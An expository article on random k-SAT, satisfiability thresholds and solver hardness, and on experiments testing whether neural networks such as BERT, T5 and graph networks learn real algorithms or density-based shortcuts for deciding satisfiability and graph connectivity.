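# Using satisfiability phase transitions to test whether neural networks learn algorithms or shortcuts

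## Satisfiability, random formulas and the threshold

Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of deciding whether the variables of a logical formula can take values that make the formula true. It was the first problem proved NP-complete, meaning that a fast method for SAT would yield a fast method for a large family of problems, including scheduling and packing. SAT is also unusually convenient for experiments because a short program can generate unlimited new formulas, a solver can label each one satisfiable or unsatisfiable, and increasing the ratio of clauses to variables takes the formulas from easy to hard and back to easy.

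That convenience is why researchers use SAT to study neural networks. A network that nearly always labels formulas correctly as satisfiable or unsatisfiable may have learned a procedure that decides the question, or it may have picked up some regularity of its training formulas that usually goes with the right answer. Accuracy alone does not show which. Random formulas help because mathematicians and physicists have spent more than thirty years working out how they behave, so an experimenter can change the formulas in a known way and check whether the network remains accurate.

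### One formula, worked by hand

A variable is either true or false. A literal is a variable or its negation, written a or ¬a. A clause joins literals with "or" (∨), so it holds if at least one of its literals is true. A formula in conjunctive normal form, the usual input format, joins clauses with "and", so it holds only if every clause does. The problem is called 2-SAT if every clause has two literals and 3-SAT if every clause has three. An assignment that makes every clause hold is a witness. Finding a witness can take a very long time, but checking one takes a single pass over the clauses.

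Here is a 3-SAT formula with four variables and seven clauses:

1. a ∨ b ∨ c
2. a ∨ b ∨ ¬c
3. a ∨ ¬b ∨ d
4. a ∨ ¬b ∨ ¬d
5. ¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ c
6. ¬a ∨ b ∨ d
7. ¬a ∨ ¬c ∨ ¬d

Each clause is false for exactly one setting of its three variables. The fourth variable can be either true or false, so each clause rules out two of the sixteen possible assignments. No two clauses in this formula rule out the same assignment, so together they rule out fourteen and leave two. In one, a, b and c are true and d is false. In the other, a and d are true and b and c are false. Enumeration, the crudest method, finds these two by trying all sixteen. It works on every formula, but the number of assignments to try doubles with each extra variable, from 1,024 for 10 variables to about 4 × 10^22 for 75.

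Fixing a leaves a 2-SAT problem, which a fast method can solve without guessing. If a is false, clauses 5 to 7 already hold and the first four shrink to b ∨ c, b ∨ ¬c, ¬b ∨ d and ¬b ∨ ¬d. A two-literal clause p ∨ q means that if p is false then q must be true, and if q is false then p must be true. The implication graph has a point for each literal and an arrow for each of these implications. Here b leads to d (from the third clause) and d leads to ¬b (from the fourth), while ¬b leads to c and c leads back to b. So b and ¬b each force the other, and no value of b can satisfy all four clauses.

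When a is true, the first four clauses hold and the last three reduce to ¬b ∨ c, b ∨ d and ¬c ∨ ¬d. The arrows now form two separate loops, b → c → ¬d → b and ¬b → d → ¬c → ¬b. Making every literal on one loop true gives the first witness, and doing the same on the other loop gives the second. In general, a 2-SAT formula is satisfiable exactly when no variable and its negation can reach each other along the arrows, a test that *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) gives in its preliminaries. A computer can check this in time proportional to the length of the formula.

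3-SAT has no comparable shortcut through a graph. Its classical procedure is DPLL (named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland), which guesses a variable's value, derives the consequences and undoes the guess if they conflict. It derives them by unit propagation: when all but one of a clause's literals are false, the last one must be true. On the example, DPLL might begin by guessing that a is false. This doesn't yet force any other value, so it also guesses that b is false. Clause 1 then forces c to be true, which makes every literal in clause 2 false and causes a conflict. DPLL goes back to its latest guess and makes b true instead, but clause 3 then forces d to be true and clause 4 fails. Both values of b lead to a conflict when a is false, so a must be true. A third guess, that b is false, forces d to be true through clause 6 and c to be false through clause 7, and every clause is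 satisfied.

The search took three guesses and two conflicts. Counts like these are the usual measure of solver hardness, the work a classical solver needs on a formula. Modern solvers extend DPLL with conflict-driven clause learning. After a conflict, they work out which guesses caused it, add a clause that rules out that combination, and can undo several guesses at once. MiniSat, which supplies the correct labels in several of the network experiments, is a solver of this type.

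Local search starts with a complete assignment and repairs it. WalkSAT, the best-known example, picks a failing clause at random and flips one of its variables, sometimes chosen at random, otherwise the one whose flip breaks the fewest clauses that now hold. If all four variables in the example start false, only clause 1 fails. Flipping a, b or c would fix clause 1 but break one other clause, so WalkSAT chooses among them at random. If it flips c, clause 2 fails and there is another tie. If it then flips a, clause 6 fails, and setting b to true fixes that clause without breaking any others, which gives the first witness. On an unsatisfiable formula, WalkSAT would keep flipping variables until stopped. Local search can never prove that a formula has no witness, whereas enumeration and DPLL can, given enough time.

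Many results in complexity theory had rested on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that every method for 3-SAT takes exponential time on some formulas. In October 2026, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* refuted it with a deterministic algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than c^n for any fixed c above 1. The algorithm was found by an internal Claude model and formalized in the proof language Lean 4. The result describes growth as n goes to infinity, so it does not change the solver measurements below, which concern formulas with tens or hundreds of variables.

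### Random formulas and the first-moment bound

A random k-SAT formula has n variables and m clauses. Each clause contains k different variables chosen at random, each negated independently with probability 1/2. The ratio α = m/n is called the clause density. Nearly every formula is satisfiable at low α, where the clauses rarely conflict, and almost none are at high α. For large n this change is abrupt, and the density at which it happens is called the satisfiability threshold.

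A short calculation shows that there must be an upper limit. Take any one assignment. A random clause fails under it only if all k literals come out false, which has probability 2^−k, so the assignment survives a clause with probability 1 − 2^−k and survives m independent clauses with probability (1 − 2^−k)^m. There are 2^n assignments. If Z is the number of witnesses, its average over random formulas is therefore

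E[Z] = 2^n (1 − 2^−k)^m.

*The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas* (Gamarnik, 2026) bounds the threshold from above using Markov's inequality, which implies that the probability that a formula has a satisfying assignment is at most the average number of satisfying assignments. For a random formula with n variables and m = αn clauses, this average is [2(1 − 2^−k)^α]^n. It tends to zero as n grows if α exceeds ln 2 / (−ln(1 − 2^−k)), so the threshold is at most about 5.19 for k = 3 and 2.41 for k = 2.

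The true thresholds are lower, about 4.267 for 3-SAT and exactly 1 for 2-SAT. The gap exists because a tiny minority of formulas with enormous numbers of witnesses can keep the average number of witnesses, E[Z], large even past the threshold. For example, nearly all 3-SAT formulas with 1,000 variables and 4,500 clauses are unsatisfiable, since their density of 4.5 is above the threshold, but E[Z] is still about 10^40.

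Witnesses are so numerous because a formula that has one tends to have many. Starting from a witness, a variable can be flipped without breaking the formula unless it supplies the only true literal in some clause. A satisfied clause has one of seven patterns of true and false literals, and three of these have a single true literal. At 4.5 clauses per variable, each variable is therefore the only support for 4.5 × 3/7, or about 1.9, clauses on average. Roughly e^−1.9 of the variables, or about 145 in a thousand, are not the only support for any clause and can be flipped. A few of these flips conflict, but about a hundred can be made in any combination, which gives 2^100 witnesses. The average number of witnesses can therefore stay huge well past the ratio at which a typical formula stops having any.

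For k = 2, the implication graph shows that the real threshold is at α = 1. Each clause contributes two arrows and there are 2n literals, so a literal has on average 2m/2n = α outgoing arrows. Below α = 1, chains of implications die out after a few steps. Above it, they branch faster than they end, a large part of the graph becomes mutually reachable, and eventually some variable and its negation imply each other, which makes the formula unsatisfiable.

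### Which thresholds are proved

Václav Chvátal and Bruce Reed conjectured in 1992 that a fixed threshold exists for every k, and proved that it is 1 for k = 2. Andreas Goerdt proved the k = 2 result independently. For larger k, Ehud Friedgut showed in 1999 that the transition is sharp, meaning that the range of densities over which the probability of satisfiability falls from near one to near zero narrows as n grows. His theorem leaves open whether this range converges to a fixed density. Jian Ding, Allan Sly and Nike Sun later proved that the threshold exists and determined its location for all sufficiently large k, which does not include k = 3.

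The remaining cases were proved in 2026. Until then, as Carenini (2026) notes in a first report, the best explicit bound on the window derived from Friedgut's theorem was of order n/log log n clauses, and it had not been improved in more than twenty-five years. Emmanuel Abbe and Andrea Montanari had shown that a somewhat better bound would be enough to fix the window's location. Carenini proved such a bound in a second report, and so showed that a limiting threshold exists for every k from 3 upwards. OpenAI published another proof shortly afterwards, which Gamarnik has rewritten for human readers.

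Frozen variables, the key notion in the OpenAI proof, also explain why the transition is sharp. A variable is frozen if it has the same value in every satisfying assignment. A new clause makes a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable exactly when all the clause's variables are frozen at values that make their literals false. If f of the n variables are frozen, a random clause does this with probability (f/(2n))^k. When half the variables are frozen and k = 3, the probability is 1/64, so the formula stays satisfiable for a few dozen more clauses on average, whether it has a thousand variables or a million. The proof bounds how many clauses can be added while a formula is satisfiable and has many frozen variables, which shows that the window is narrow without using Friedgut's theorem.

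The value 4.267 comes from the cavity method, which physicists developed for disordered magnets and then applied to SAT by treating each violated clause as a unit of energy. The method predicts that witnesses form separate clusters near the threshold (discussed in the section on graph networks), and that the threshold is the density at which the estimated number of clusters falls to zero. Vorobyev (2026), in *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold*, traces the best proven upper bound from 5.191, the first-moment bound, through 4.506 and 4.4898 to 4.268. A month later, Achlioptas and Vorobyev (2026), in *The random k-SAT threshold is at most the survey propagation prediction*, proved that for every k the threshold is at most the physicists' value, which is just under 4.26679 for k = 3. The best lower bound from analyzing algorithms that find witnesses is only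 3.52.

| k | First-moment bound | Threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.41 | 1 | Existence and value proved |
| 3 | 5.19 | 4.267 | Existence proved; value proved as an upper bound, otherwise predicted |
| 4 | 10.74 | 9.932 | As for k = 3 |
| 5 | 21.83 | 21.117 | As for k = 3 |

Panchenko (2026), in *The satisfiability threshold for random K-SAT and the zero-temperature Mézard–Parisi formula*, has since given an exact formula for the threshold at every k, as the largest density at which a certain minimization has the value zero. His theorem also answers a question Gamarnik had listed as open, by showing that at any fixed density above the threshold, even the best assignment to a large formula violates a fixed fraction of its clauses. The minimization ranges over hierarchies of any depth, and the physicists' value of 4.267 for k = 3 comes from the shallowest kind. It is still unknown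 whether deeper ones would lower it.

Papers on neural networks tend to quote 4.267 as settled. Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, even cite Ding, Sly and Sun's theorem for it, which is proved only for large k. This makes very little practical difference, since computer experiments agree with the prediction and no test of a network comes close to resolving the third decimal. The size of the formulas matters far more.

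### Where solvers work hardest

The work done by a DPLL-type solver rises to a peak near the threshold as α increases, then falls. Zhang and colleagues show this for random 3-SAT with 75 variables. MiniSat's median number of branching decisions is low at low density, highest near 4.26, and low again at higher density, while the share of satisfiable formulas drops from nearly one to nearly zero over the same range. K-Dense (2026), an AI company, ran a plain DPLL solver on 1,120 random formulas and found the highest median time at α = 4.4 for both sizes tested, 12.7 milliseconds with 50 variables and 254 with 100. The peak's location is approximate because the densities were 0.2 apart, with as few as 20 formulas at each, but the twentyfold rise in time when n doubled is clear. Solving time at the transition grows quickly with formula size. Cameron, Chen and colleagues (2020) report in *Predicting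 Propositional Satisfiability via End-to-End Learning* that solvers need milliseconds for 100 variables, several seconds for 300 and several hours for 600.

The 2-SAT threshold gives a rough explanation of the peak. Suppose a solver has set a fraction f of the variables, more or less at random. A three-literal clause is reduced to two literals if exactly one of its variables is set and that variable's literal is false, which has probability (3/2) f(1 − f)². Dividing the number of these clauses by the number of unset variables gives a 2-SAT formula with density (3/2) α f(1 − f). Once that density passes 1, the 2-SAT formula is almost surely unsatisfiable, in which case the branch cannot lead to a solution.

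At α = 4.27, the hidden 2-SAT formula reaches density 1 when the solver has set about 19 per cent of the variables. At α = 10, it does so at 7 per cent. With 100 variables, the first search tree is 19 guesses deep and has up to half a million branches, while the second is 7 deep and has up to 128. Real solvers propagate and choose their variables with care, so they find contradictions earlier than this count suggests, but they too detect wrong guesses sooner when there are more clauses. Below α = 8/3 (about 2.67), the hidden formula never reaches density 1, and unguided guessing often finds a solution with little backtracking. Formulas near the threshold are hard because they have few satisfying assignments or none, most early guesses are wrong, and the solver must go far down each branch to discover this.

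So the peak depends on how solvers of this type work as well as on the formulas. 2-SAT also has a threshold, at α = 1, but an algorithm using the implication graph decides every 2-SAT formula in linear time, including those at the threshold. Each local search solver has its own algorithmic threshold, the density above which it stops finding witnesses for large formulas. Difficulty can also be measured by the length of the shortest proof of unsatisfiability instead of the number of conflicts. These measures may not reflect what is hard for a neural network, though a good part of the literature assumes that they do.

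### Small formulas behave differently

Thresholds are defined in the limit of large n. With few variables, the probability of satisfiability falls gradually as density increases, and the crossover, the density at which half the formulas are satisfiable, is higher than the threshold. The first-moment formula shows why we should expect this. For any n, adding about 17 3-SAT clauses reduces the average number of witnesses tenfold. Those 17 clauses raise α by 0.017 with 1,000 variables and by 1.7 with 10.

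An empirical formula by James Crawford and Larry Auton puts the crossover, where half of the formulas are satisfiable, at about 4.258n + 58.26n^(−2/3) clauses. Cameron and colleagues used it to generate their data. Dividing by n gives these densities.

| Variables | Crossover α from the fit |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5.51 |
| 20 | 4.65 |
| 40 | 4.38 |
| 100 | 4.29 |
| 600 | 4.26 |

The figure for 10 variables is less reliable than the others because it extrapolates an empirical fit a long way. The fit also approaches 4.258 as the number of variables grows, slightly below the predicted threshold. It works well for mid-sized formulas, giving crossovers of 4.34 at 50 variables and 4.29 at 100, close to the 4.37 and 4.27 that K-Dense measured.

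The theorems' guarantees about the width of the transition are of no use at these sizes. The OpenAI proof shows that the number of clauses at which a growing 3-SAT formula first becomes unsatisfiable has a standard deviation of at most order n^(5/6). The corresponding bound for density is of order n^(−1/6), which shrinks only tenfold when n grows a millionfold. Measured curves steepen much faster, and K-Dense could see the difference between 50 and 100 variables. Finding the width at 20 variables still requires measuring it.

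How clauses are drawn also matters at small n. Some authors draw the literals of a clause independently, so a variable can appear twice. Gamarnik shows that this does not change the limiting threshold. With 10 variables, though, 28 per cent of three-literal clauses drawn this way contain a repeated variable, and such a clause either has fewer than three distinct literals or is true under every assignment. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn that how the crossover approaches its limit depends on the generator and the estimator.

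The effect of formula size matters because most network experiments use small formulas. Hazra and colleagues tested language models on formulas with 1 to 10 variables. *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues, 2026) provides training sets for graph networks with 16 to 256 variables. At α = 4.27, a 10-variable formula has 43 clauses, but the fit gives an even split between satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas at 55. Most formulas drawn at that ratio will therefore be satisfiable, and a network that always answers "satisfiable" will score better than chance. It is sensible to measure the crossover for the formula size and generator in use.

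### Algorithm or shortcut

An algorithm for SAT gives the right answer on every formula it can finish within its limits on time, memory or network layers. A shortcut is a rule that predicts the answer well on one distribution of formulas without deciding satisfiability in general. The threshold theorem gives an extreme example, a rule that ignores the literals and answers "satisfiable" if the ratio of clauses to variables is below the threshold. For random formulas at any fixed ratio away from the threshold, the probability that this rule is wrong goes to zero as the number of variables grows.

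A rule that predicts satisfiability from density alone is easy to defeat. The eight clauses that contain a, b and c with every possible combination of negations form an unsatisfiable formula, because each of the eight settings of a, b and c violates one of them. Adding a few hundred satisfiable clauses on a thousand other variables leaves the formula unsatisfiable but brings its density far below 1, so the rule predicts "satisfiable". DPLL finds the contradiction once it branches on a, b and c. Such a formula would almost never appear in a random sample, so testing a model trained on random formulas on it is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the training formulas and the test formulas. Most of the experiments in this field involve some kind of distribution shift.

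The resources in the definition must be specified carefully, especially for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer passes a sequence of tokens through a fixed number of layers, and in each layer every position can use information from other positions. The fixed number of layers limits how many steps it can perform in sequence. Chain of thought, the text that a language model writes before its answer, relaxes this limit because each token the model writes becomes part of its input for the next. Hazra and colleagues summarize the theoretical results. Without chain of thought, a transformer cannot solve 2-SAT in general unless the complexity classes L and NL are equal, and most researchers believe they are different. With T steps of chain of thought, a transformer can in principle solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of size T can.

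So failure on larger or denser formulas doesn't show that a network has learned a shortcut. DPLL with a cap of a thousand conflicts is an algorithm, but it would hardly ever finish on 600-variable formulas near the threshold. On reaching the cap, it would return no answer, whereas a network trained to output "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable" always returns one of the two.

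## What a network can guess without solving, and when training teaches it to guess

To judge a network's accuracy, an experimenter needs to know what a rule with no logic in it would score on the same formulas. The simplest such rule looks only at the clause density α. Write p(α) for the share of satisfiable formulas at density α. The best guess is the more common answer, which is right with probability max(p(α), 1 − p(α)). Over a whole test set, the density-only guesser therefore scores

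average of max(p(α), 1 − p(α)).

### What density alone is worth

The table shows this calculation for formulas spread evenly over densities from 3 to 6. The values of p are illustrative and come from an S-shaped (logistic) curve that crosses one half at α = 4.34, roughly the crossover for 50 variables.

| Density α | Share satisfiable p | Best guess | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.25 | 1.00 | satisfiable | 1.00 |
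| 3.75 | 0.95 | satisfiable | 0.95 |
| 4.25 | 0.61 | satisfiable | 0.61 |
| 4.75 | 0.11 | unsatisfiable | 0.89 |
| 5.25 | 0.01 | unsatisfiable | 0.99 |
| 5.75 | 0.00 | unsatisfiable | 1.00 |

The last column averages 0.91, so a network that scores 91 per cent on this test set may have learned only to compare the number of clauses with the number of variables. The labels give no warning of this. About 45 per cent of the formulas are satisfiable, and a constant answer scores at most 55 per cent. (On the three lowest densities alone, always answering "satisfiable" scores 85 per cent, which flatters language models that lean towards that answer.)

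Restricting the densities to a narrow band around the crossover removes most of this advantage. On the same curve, p is 0.61 at α = 4.25, 0.49 at 4.35 and 0.37 at 4.45. The guesser's average score across those three densities is (0.61 + 0.51 + 0.63)/3, or 58 per cent. At the crossover, it is 50 per cent.

Over a fixed range of densities, testing on larger formulas makes guessing easier. If the fraction of satisfiable formulas follows a logistic curve, the guesser's error rate is about 0.3 times the width of the drop from 90 to 10 per cent satisfiable, divided by the width of the range. Friedgut's theorem, as *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions* (2026) states it, implies that this error rate approaches zero as formulas grow.

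Sampling near the crossover is the usual remedy. In *Natural Language Satisfiability*, Madusanka, Pratt-Hartmann and Batista-Navarro (2025) generate sets of English sentences and keep only the settings where between 35 and 65 per cent of the sets are satisfiable. They consider success on problems drawn uniformly over all settings a poor test of whether a model has learned any logic. Within their band, the guesser cannot exceed 65 per cent, and it scores 57.5 per cent if the values of p are evenly spread. When the sentences contain transitive verbs as well as nouns, density can be measured by two numbers, sentences per noun and sentences per verb. A guesser can use both, so the band becomes a region in the plane of these two ratios.

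Balancing the two answers at every density also removes the cue, but away from the crossover it requires discarding many formulas. If a share q of the formulas has the rarer answer, a balanced set can keep only a share 2q of all the formulas generated. Where one formula in a thousand is unsatisfiable, that means generating 500 formulas for each one kept. The rare formulas may also have distinctive features, such as a handful of clauses that contradict each other.

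### Cues that survive at the threshold

Formulas with the same density still differ in ways that a program can measure quickly, such as how lopsided their signs are. At α = 4.26 each variable occurs 12.8 times on average, and by chance its positive and negative occurrences differ by about 2.9. Giving every variable its more frequent sign makes about 61 per cent of the literals true, so a clause fails with probability of about 0.39³, or 6 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for a random assignment. A more lopsided formula is therefore more likely to have a satisfying assignment.

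Xu, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2012), in *Predicting Satisfiability at the Phase Transition*, measured how far such cues go. They generated 1,000 random 3-SAT formulas at each of 21 sizes, from 100 to 600 variables, all at the crossover. For each formula they computed 61 features, leaving out any that come from running a solver briefly, since a brief run can solve a small formula outright. A decision forest, which takes a majority vote among 99 decision trees, then predicted satisfiability with an accuracy between 68 and 76 per cent depending on size. There was no sign of a decline for larger formulas. At 600 variables, where solvers need hours, the forest scored 73 per cent. (The labels there are slightly soft. No solver finished 117 of the 1,000 largest formulas, and Xu and colleagues counted them as unsatisfiable.)

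Two of the 61 features account for most of the predictive accuracy. One is the average imbalance between a variable's positive and negated occurrences. The other comes from a linear program in which variables may take any value between 0 and 1, ¬x counts as 1 − x, and the literals of each clause must add up to at least 1. Setting every variable to 1/2 always meets these conditions, because the three literals in each clause then add up to 3/2, so the program cannot prove a 3-SAT formula unsatisfiable. The program maximizes the sum of the literals over all clauses, which pushes each variable towards its more frequent sign until a clause's constraint stops it. The feature is the standard deviation of the variables' distances from the nearest whole number, divided by the mean distance. If a fraction q of the variables end at 1/2 and the rest at 0 or 1, this equals √((1 − q)/q), which is large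 when few variables end at 1/2.

Xu and colleagues built a single decision tree from these two features, using only formulas with 100 variables. It answers "satisfiable" if the linear-program feature is above average or the formula is lopsided, and "unsatisfiable" otherwise. It was right more than 65 per cent of the time at every size up to 600 variables, once they had rescaled the features for each size. They conjecture that its accuracy will stay a fixed margin above 50 per cent however large the formulas become. The realistic baseline for a network at the threshold is therefore around 65 to 75 per cent, so a result of 70 per cent is not evidence of search.

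Cameron and colleagues asked in 2020 whether networks could find such cues in the raw formula. They collected 5,000 satisfiable and 5,000 unsatisfiable formulas from the crossover at each of 11 sizes, from 100 to 600 variables, and held out a tenth for testing. They trained two kinds of network. The exchangeable network has eight layers, and its output doesn't depend on the order of the clauses or variables. The message-passing network, taken from an earlier system, NeuroSAT, passes information between literals and clauses for 32 rounds. Both did slightly better when also trained to predict a witness, and the table gives results for those versions.

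| Method | 100 variables | 600 variables | 600 variables, after training on 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision forest on hand-made features | 70.2% | 81.3% | 73.9% |
| Exchangeable network | 72.6% | 83.7% | 80.9% |
| Message-passing network | 75.1% | 81.8% | 68.3% |

With about 1,000 test formulas per size, a score near 80 per cent has a standard error of 1.3 points, so the differences at 600 variables could be noise. The averages over all 11 sizes are more reliable, at 79 per cent for both networks and 73 for the forest. Two cruder methods failed. A convolutional network, which is sensitive to the order of clauses and variables, scored at most 50.5 per cent, and copying the label of the most similar training formula at most 53.

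The exchangeable network did better on larger formulas. A solver with a fixed compute budget would do worse, because it would finish fewer of them. A statistical estimate can improve with size, because averages over more variables fluctuate less. Cameron and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, having found that the network's internal representations of different formulas become less spread out as the formulas grow. When they removed clauses at random from an unsatisfiable formula, its representation moved towards the satisfiable side, but a network that only estimated how constrained a formula is would behave the same way. These networks most likely learned a better version of the two-feature tree.

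In later studies, researchers have often had graph networks produce a witness instead of a yes-or-no answer, since a witness is much harder to guess. For yes-or-no answers, Zhang and colleagues used matched pairs of formulas in their 2026 evaluation of language models, because a small edit that changes the answer leaves most of a formula's statistics nearly unchanged.

### Why more training data does not remove the cues

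These cues are available to a network, but training may not make the network rely on them. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested whether it does, using a problem far easier than 3-SAT. Each problem in its dataset, SimpleLogic, lists some facts, some rules of the form "if A and B, then C", and a query to prove. Applying the rules to known facts until nothing new follows always settles the query. This procedure is unit propagation, and it never requires a guess. The problems have 5 to 30 statements that can be true or false, and need up to six steps of reasoning.

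The network was BERT, a 12-layer transformer from 2018. Zhang, Li and colleagues first set its weights by hand so that each layer after the first carried out one step. This version solved every problem of up to ten steps, so BERT's architecture can represent a correct solution. They then trained BERT in the ordinary way on 560,000 problems generated by either of two methods. The rules-first method draws facts and rules at random and works out the answer. The labels-first method assigns true or false to each statement and then draws facts and rules that fit. Either method can produce every problem in the collection.

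| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules-first | Rules-first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules-first | Labels-first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Labels-first | Labels-first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Labels-first | Rules-first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |

The model trained on rules-first problems stayed accurate for three or four steps on labels-first problems and then declined, which would fit a network that propagates correctly for a few steps and guesses beyond that. The model trained on labels-first problems fell to 67 per cent on rules-first problems that needed a single step, which is hard to reconcile with any working form of propagation. Training on both kinds restored nearly perfect scores on both. But when Zhang, Li and colleagues changed the labels-first generator slightly, so that statements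 tended to have more alternative proofs, accuracy at six steps fell to 55 per cent.

They traced part of the problem to the number of rules. An extra rule can make more statements provable but never fewer, so the answer is more often "yes" in problems with more rules, however the problems are generated. In the rules-first data, the query was provable in 50 per cent of problems with 38 rules and 93 per cent of those with 80. Clause density gives a similar clue in SAT, because an extra clause can remove satisfying assignments but never add any.

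To test whether BERT used this cue, they built a version of the rules-first data in which the number of rules barely predicted the answer. On this balanced data, the original model's accuracy on six-step problems fell from 95.5 to 88.3 per cent. A model trained on the balanced data scored 68.1 per cent on six-step labels-first problems, compared with 57.3 per cent for the original model. Removing this one cue narrowed the gap between rules-first and labels-first accuracy, but most of it remained.

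Removing several cues at once soon becomes impractical. If a combination of cues predicts "yes" with probability 0.908, balancing it requires generating about 5.5 times as much data as one keeps. Adding a second cue raised the probability to 0.975 and the factor to 20, and adding a third raised them to 0.991 and 55.6. Zhang, Li and colleagues conclude that jointly removing all statistical features is infeasible, since one could define endlessly many. Their argument is persuasive when the data come from drawing random problems and discarding the surplus. It is weaker as a general claim about learning, because an experimenter can construct matched problems directly, and because a network doesn't necessarily rely on a cue just because it is in the data.

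### Training near the threshold

In another 2022 study, *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability*, Richardson and Sabharwal varied the source of the training formulas but not the architecture. They turned random 3-SAT formulas into English rules about food, such as "If carrot and not steak then apples", and trained T5, a language model with 770 million parameters, to label them. One training set came from near the crossover, with 40 to 60 per cent of formulas satisfiable. A second came from a wide range of densities, and a third only from the easy extremes. The training formulas all had 10 variables, and the test formulas had 5 to 10.

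| Training formulas | Accuracy on easy tests | Accuracy on tests near the crossover |
|---|---|---|
| Near the crossover | 92.4% | 86.4% |
| Wide range | 89.7% | 78.7% |
| Easy extremes | 88.4% | 77.1% |

Training near the crossover gave the best results, even on easy formulas. Training on a wide range of densities was hardly better than training on the extremes, presumably because most formulas in a wide range are easy anyway. These results fit the idea that networks tend to rely on density when it predicts the answer. Over a wide range, density gives most of the right answers, so a network gains little by learning anything else. Near the crossover, density is little help in predicting the answer, so the network has more to gain from learning something else.

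Richardson and Sabharwal also examined RuleTaker, a popular test of rule-based reasoning in English. When its problems were converted to SAT, a standard solver solved the median one without guesses or conflicts. Models trained on RuleTaker scored about 98 per cent on its own test set, but 58 to 60 per cent on problems in the same style from near the crossover, where always giving the same answer would score 50 per cent. Schlegel, Pavlov and Pratt-Hartmann (2022) reached a similar conclusion using other controlled fragments of English, on which transformers performed surprisingly well but appeared to overfit to superficial patterns.

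Better sampling did not produce an algorithm that scales. The strongest food-rules model was trained on formulas with 5 to 12 variables. On formulas near the crossover, it scored 81 per cent with 20 variables, 73 with 30 and 52 with 50. Its score on easy formulas also fell, to 59 per cent with 50 variables. Those formulas come from the extremes of density, where the density-only guesser would be right nearly every time, so the model had not learned a density rule that carries over to larger formulas. The inputs were also far longer than anything in training, so the low scores may reflect that length, a lack of logic, or both.

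### When the right answer is out of reach

These studies show that the training distribution matters, but they do not explain how gradient descent ends up with one rule and not the other. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICML 2026) supplies a mechanism for a simpler problem, in which the network must determine whether a path joins each pair of nodes in a graph.

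The correct method uses a matrix A with a 1 wherever an edge joins two nodes, and 1s along the diagonal. An entry of A^k is positive exactly when its two nodes are at most k steps apart. In the simplified transformer that Ye and colleagues analyze, each layer can multiply three copies of its current matrix, which triples the reach. After L layers the reach is 3^L steps, so two layers reach 9 steps and three reach 27. They prove that L layers are enough for every graph whose diameter (the longest shortest path between connected nodes) is at most 3^L, and that no such network with nonnegative weights handles every graph of diameter 3^L + 1. Trained networks, whose weights could be negative, had the same limit. They were over 99 per cent accurate on pairs within reach and unreliable beyond it.

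If the network treats all nodes alike, its weights split into two parts. One computes the powers of A. The other ignores paths and adds up the nodes' degrees (how many neighbors they have), so that two nodes with many neighbors count as connected. This is often right in a random graph, because nodes with many neighbors tend to belong to the same large component.

When a two-layer network trains on a connected pair 12 steps apart, its path-finding part outputs zero whatever its weights. Only the degree-counting part can reduce the error, so training strengthens it. Pairs with no path between them weaken it, because degree counting wrongly labels some of them connected. Both parts grow early in training, while the network still has many easy pairs to get right. Later, degree counting fades if nearly all the training graphs are within the path-finding part's reach, and stays if a sizeable share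 are beyond it.

Ye and colleagues trained ordinary two-layer transformers on a billion random graphs with 20 nodes. The networks were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind, but on graphs made of two separate chains of ten nodes they got almost none entirely right, although no path there is longer than 9 steps. They also failed on graphs made of two separate groups of ten nodes, with every node joined to all the others in its group, where any rule based on degrees would fail too. Adding layers did not help. When trained only on graphs with a diameter of at most 9, the same architecture handled the chains and did better on the groups. Including a small share of graphs beyond the network's reach did no harm. But when the training graphs all had diameters well within reach, the network failed to extend its method to longer paths.

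This is stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy under distribution shift, since changing only the data changed which rule the network learned. But it does not account for BERT, which learned cues even though hand-set weights showed that it could solve every SimpleLogic problem. The proof also requires the penalty for wrong guesses on unconnected pairs to outweigh the gain from right guesses on connected pairs. A cue as strong as the number of rules might violate that condition even when the network can solve every problem.

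### From paths to 2-SAT

Connectivity matters for satisfiability because a network that could compute reachability in the implication graph could decide 2-SAT. Ye and colleagues' theorems do not directly apply here, because their graphs are undirected and implication graphs are directed. However, the same two kinds of rule are available to a network.

The counterpart of degree counting is counting how often each literal occurs, which gives the number of arrows leaving its negation. Fixing a as false in the seven-clause formula from the previous section left this unsatisfiable 2-SAT formula:

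(b ∨ c) ∧ (b ∨ ¬c) ∧ (¬b ∨ d) ∧ (¬b ∨ ¬d).

Exchanging ¬c in the second clause with d in the third gives

(b ∨ c) ∧ (b ∨ d) ∧ (¬b ∨ ¬c) ∧ (¬b ∨ ¬d),

which is satisfied when b is true and c and d are false. Every literal occurs equally often in both formulas, so any rule based on those counts gives both the same answer and gets one of them wrong. A rule that follows the arrows can tell them apart.

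Path length also complicates the advice to train near the threshold. A literal in a large random 2-SAT formula has α outgoing arrows on average, so below the threshold it leads to roughly α^10 others by chains of ten arrows. That is 0.001 at α = 0.5, 0.35 at α = 0.9 and 1 at the threshold, α = 1. A network that can follow chains of up to nine arrows would miss almost nothing at low density, but longer chains are common at the threshold. Formulas near the threshold, where density is useless as a cue, are therefore also the most likely to exceed a shallow network's reach, and on Ye and colleagues' account such examples teach counting. An experimenter can avoid this conflict by using formulas with few enough variables for the number of layers, since even the longest chains at the threshold are then short.

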